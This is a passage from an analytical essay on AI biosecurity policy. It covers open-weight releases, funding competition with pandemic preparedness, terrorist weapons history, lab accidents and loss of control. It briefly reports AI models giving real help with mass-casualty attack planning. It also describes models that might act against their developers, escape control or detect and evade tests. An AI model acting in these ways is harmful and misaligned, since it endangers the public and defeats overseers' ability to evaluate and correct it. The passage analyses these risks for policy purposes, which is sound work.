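The most direct trade-off between biosecurity and other work would be within NIST. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would authorise $5 million a year for DNA-screening work from 2026 to 2030, and take it from the sum already authorised for NIST's laboratories. According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill also covers risks from AI. If it passed without a larger total, other laboratory work could lose up to $25 million in authorised funding over five years. Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

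### The argument over open weights

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that people can download open models, modify them and run them without company oversight. This is the central biological argument against releasing a model's weights, and the warning is correct because classifiers, account bans and vetting all depend on the developer running the model. But whether the argument justifies a restriction depends on how much a particular release adds to what people can already get, a point 1a3orn raised in objecting to the MIT hackathon.

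Some critics also questioned the motives behind warnings about AI risk. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture the regulation of AI. He was referring to fears of AI in general, but the charge also fits warnings about biological risk well, since a company that sells access to a closed model benefits if regulation stops its competitors from giving theirs away. Meta was giving away its Llama models at the time, so it also had an interest in how AI was regulated.

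The policies that followed give some idea of how much influence the argument had, though neither side's motives can settle whether the danger is real. The 2023 executive order asked the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. In July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks instead. A year later the AI Action Plan both encouraged open-weight models and called for DNA screening. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has passed no law that gives regulators broad powers over AI.

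American law has done little to restrict open competitors, so if companies raised concerns about biological risk for that purpose, they have mostly failed. They have also accepted limits that hurt their own business. For about two months in 2026, Anthropic kept its best public model from helping with almost all biology, which annoyed customers it had been trying to attract. The charge of self-interest is more persuasive when applied to what companies ask of others, such as screening by DNA suppliers, than to the limits they put on their own products.

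### Natural pandemics and public health

American public health has shrunk considerably since 2025. In March 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut its workforce from 82,000 to 62,000. In August, it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (August 2026) describes the sector as "hollowed-out", though the department told Axios that the country "remains fully equipped" to respond to threats. Recommendations reposted by The Republic of Agora (2026) call for a White House office with authority over preparedness budgets and an end to the "decline of the biodefense enterprise".

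None of this is evidence that officials moved the money to AI. The department said it cut the jobs to save money and made the vaccine decision because it doubted that the vaccines worked well enough. Nobody has produced a budget document showing that officials cut pandemic work to pay for AI safety.

Al Mauroni, a longtime analyst of chemical and biological defence, argues in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* for spending on natural pandemics instead. Mauroni supposes for the sake of argument that a model without safeguards gives an angry loner everything in the published literature. The loner must still obtain the right strain, handle it safely, grow and store it, and spread it effectively, all without telling anyone. Mauroni takes this list from Milton Leitenberg, who argued in 2005 that studies of bioterrorism exaggerated its feasibility and consequences. Mauroni writes that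 AI might help with handling, growing and storing the strain, but not with obtaining or spreading it.

He also asks why such a person wouldn't just buy a gun, why a state would want a new weapon when old ones work, and which existing terrorist group has this ambition. He would rather spend money on intelligence about known threats and on laboratory security. He doubts government should spend much on "this remote chance of technical extremism" when a natural pandemic is far more probable and could affect tens of millions of people.

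His point about the first and last steps is good, because neither laboratory trial tested them. But he explicitly excludes Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, and the gaps are smallest for trained people like Ivins. Gryphon had already found that models could help such people with the later steps. Funding decisions should also depend on how much risk the next million dollars would remove, which probability alone does not determine.

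In *Biodefense Blind Spot* (2026), Junaid Nabi, a physician and senior fellow at the Aspen Institute, makes the opposite complaint, that Washington prepares for natural outbreaks and neglects deliberate attacks. He puts federal spending on pandemic preparedness at about $20 billion in 2024, while NIST's AI centre faced a proposed 35% cut. In his view, hospital surveillance and an almost $10 billion expansion of the national medical stockpile "crowd out" the monitoring of DNA orders and suspicious equipment purchases, as well as the forensic work that could identify an attacker.

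Nabi's own figures make direct competition for money look unlikely in either direction. He cites a recommendation of $8 million to $10 million a year for NIST's work on AI safety. The upper figure is

$10 million / $20 billion = 0.05%

of the pandemic budget. AI testing on that scale could not have displaced much pandemic work. The pandemic budget could easily have paid for the testing, but Nabi doesn't show that a dollar saved on the stockpile would have gone to NIST. And if the two were rivals, one should have gained as the other lost, when in fact the administration set out to cut both.

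Nabi makes a better argument about surveillance. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention looks for variants of known pathogens in samples from patients, and he argues that it could miss a designed pathogen with no natural relatives. That is a reason to add other kinds of detection, but a poor reason to spend less on vaccines and hospitals, which help whatever the source of an outbreak. According to Wang, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins made the same point about DNA screening in November 2026, calling it one tool among many and asking for more money for vaccines and hospital readiness.

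Some of the newest plans combine several approaches to biosecurity instead of choosing between them. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report led by a former White House homeland security adviser, covers AI safeguards, DNA screening, disease detection, the tracing of attackers and emergency response in one programme. Google DeepMind announced a programme in July 2026 to help prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Neither plan is a budget, and people who write a long list of recommendations can avoid saying which they would give up.

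### The lone attacker with a virus

Hersman and Nelson (2026) accept the focus on deliberate attack but object to the kind of attack considered. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, they argue that AI companies and their advisers are "overly focused" on one person with a virus and give much less attention to states, terrorist groups, chemical weapons, non-contagious agents and home-made explosives. Rebecca Hersman used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson co-wrote the 2020 model of an attack as a chain of steps.

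Advocates of broader testing argue that tests on viruses can't replace tests on other weapons, because making a nerve agent involves different technical steps. A safety system that reacts only to signs of a pandemic might also miss someone who tries chemicals or explosives first. These advocates want to combine company data on suspicious users with classified intelligence, through partnerships in which staff on both sides have security clearances. Mauroni doubts this will ever happen, though NIST's taskforce already draws on more than ten agencies.

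The public record supports part of their complaint. Very few of the experts behind Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 seem to have covered chemical weapons. The EU code and SB 53 list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but leave out ordinary explosives. The evidence that states have been neglected is weaker, because Anthropic has a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and the possible misuse it published involved scientists with state links. Amazon's trial also covered radiological weapons, not only biology. None of this establishes that work on viruses caused the gaps, since the companies might have done nothing on explosives anyway.

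The historical record mostly supports Hersman and Nelson. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst, reviewed terrorists' attempts to make and use such weapons in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, but its nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. Al-Qaeda in Iraq put chlorine into bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the victims died from the blasts. The Islamic State taxed a population larger than New York City's and still produced only weak mustard gas. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, far fewer than the 49 killed by one untrained gunman at an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

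Bergen nevertheless concludes that AI and synthetic biology may end this run of failures. He notes that terrorists are often well educated. He and a colleague found that more than half of 79 people behind five major attacks had been to university, and all the masterminds had degrees. He also cites a test by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism in which about a third of 27 AI models gave real help with planning or making a weapon for a mass-casualty attack.

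Bergen finds the present warnings more credible than those before the Iraq war partly because they come from AI executives rather than politicians. This is a weak reason, because although the executives know their models better than any politician does, they also have products to sell and rules to influence. LeCun considered the same fact a reason for suspicion. Bergen's history is stronger evidence than his forecast, and it includes one recent case of terrorists using AI for operations. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. They had not used it for weapons of mass destruction, so the documented use falls in the area that Hersman and Nelson consider neglected.

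The best defence of the focus on pandemics is that testers can't test everything. In its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the US government that developers and evaluators have limited resources and should start with abilities that could cause "widespread pandemic-level harm". This is a good reason to put viruses before nerve agents, which can't spread as a virus can. It doesn't justify putting lone actors first, because a state or a well-funded group could release a virus too. That priority depends on the assumptions that lone actors are far more numerous and that AI may help them most, which nobody has been able to check.

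### Accidents

In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from August 2026, Hersman and Bhuvana Sudarshan argue that work on AI and biology has concentrated on deliberate harm at the expense of accidents. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments. Some will be hobbyists, new companies or poorly funded laboratories with no safety staff, who mean no harm but work at the edge of the normal rules or outside them.

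They propose that anyone who wants access to the most capable biological models should first show that their laboratory meets safety standards. They also propose a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI. Insurers, investors and grant-makers would check safety before they pay, and automated laboratories would have physical containment standards and clear conditions for stopping an experiment.

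Sudarshan and Hersman describe these measures as a complement to biosecurity, and many would guard against both accidents and deliberate misuse. A laboratory that tracks its dangerous samples makes theft harder and notices sooner when one goes missing by mistake. Near-miss reports can also expose work that someone was trying to hide. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, told Axios that he worries most about "an accidental release from a deliberate program".

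AI evaluation has focused less on accidents than on attacks. Nearly all the trials and red-teaming exercises since 2023 have tested what an attacker could do. SB 53's provision on help with weapons would not cover a model whose bad advice led a student to cause a laboratory infection by accident. The EU code is broader and mentions accidents as well as attacks. Accidents have had plenty of political attention outside AI. The May 2025 order dealt with the safety of biological research, and the Senate's screening bill would require a review of federal oversight of both biosafety and biosecurity.

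Real competition is most likely in universities. Esvelt expects the new screening policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers, who also inspect laboratories and investigate spills. If universities don't hire more officers, checking DNA purchases will leave them less time to prevent accidents. There are no figures yet because the policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027.

### Loss of control

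Some people in AI safety worry less about misuse by users than about loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' wishes and can't be stopped. Concern about biology could have drawn attention away from this danger. The Commerce Department listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" that NIST's AI centre should concentrate on, but not loss of control. However, officials who doubted that loss of control was a real danger would probably have left it out whether or not biology was on the list.

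Concern about biological weapons may also have helped draw policy attention to the risk of losing control of AI. The Future of Life Institute (2024), best known for its warnings about uncontrollable AI, called biological and chemical threats combined with AI a matter of "paramount importance". An official who finds rogue AI far-fetched may still accept that a chatbot shouldn't help with a weapon. Testing for that requires most of what testing for loss of control requires: access before release, specialist staff and a rule about what happens when a model fails. The texts adopted in Brussels and Sacramento fit this account, since both list loss of control alongside weapons.

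Anthropic intended its biology work as a template, and its safety policy later used capability thresholds for several kinds of danger. METR, known mainly for testing how well AI models act on their own, helped draft the STREAM reporting standard and published the essay on the lessons of Active Site's trial.

Only part of the biosecurity method carries over to evaluating loss of control. A threat model and a threshold agreed in advance are as useful for a model that might escape as for one that might advise an attacker. Measuring uplift is less useful, because loss of control does not require a human user. An experiment on whether a model will disobey can also fail if the model detects the test, whereas a virologist's question stays the same either way.

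Biological risks have not always received more scrutiny than other AI risks. Outside checks of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release seem to have covered other dangers but not chemical and biological ones. Determining whether biosecurity work drew money away from work on other AI risks would require a breakdown of evaluation spending by type of risk, which is not available for the leading developers or the government institutes. Among the funders of Active Site's trial, Sentinel Bio would very probably not have spent its share on research into rogue AI instead, but the Frontier Model Forum might have.
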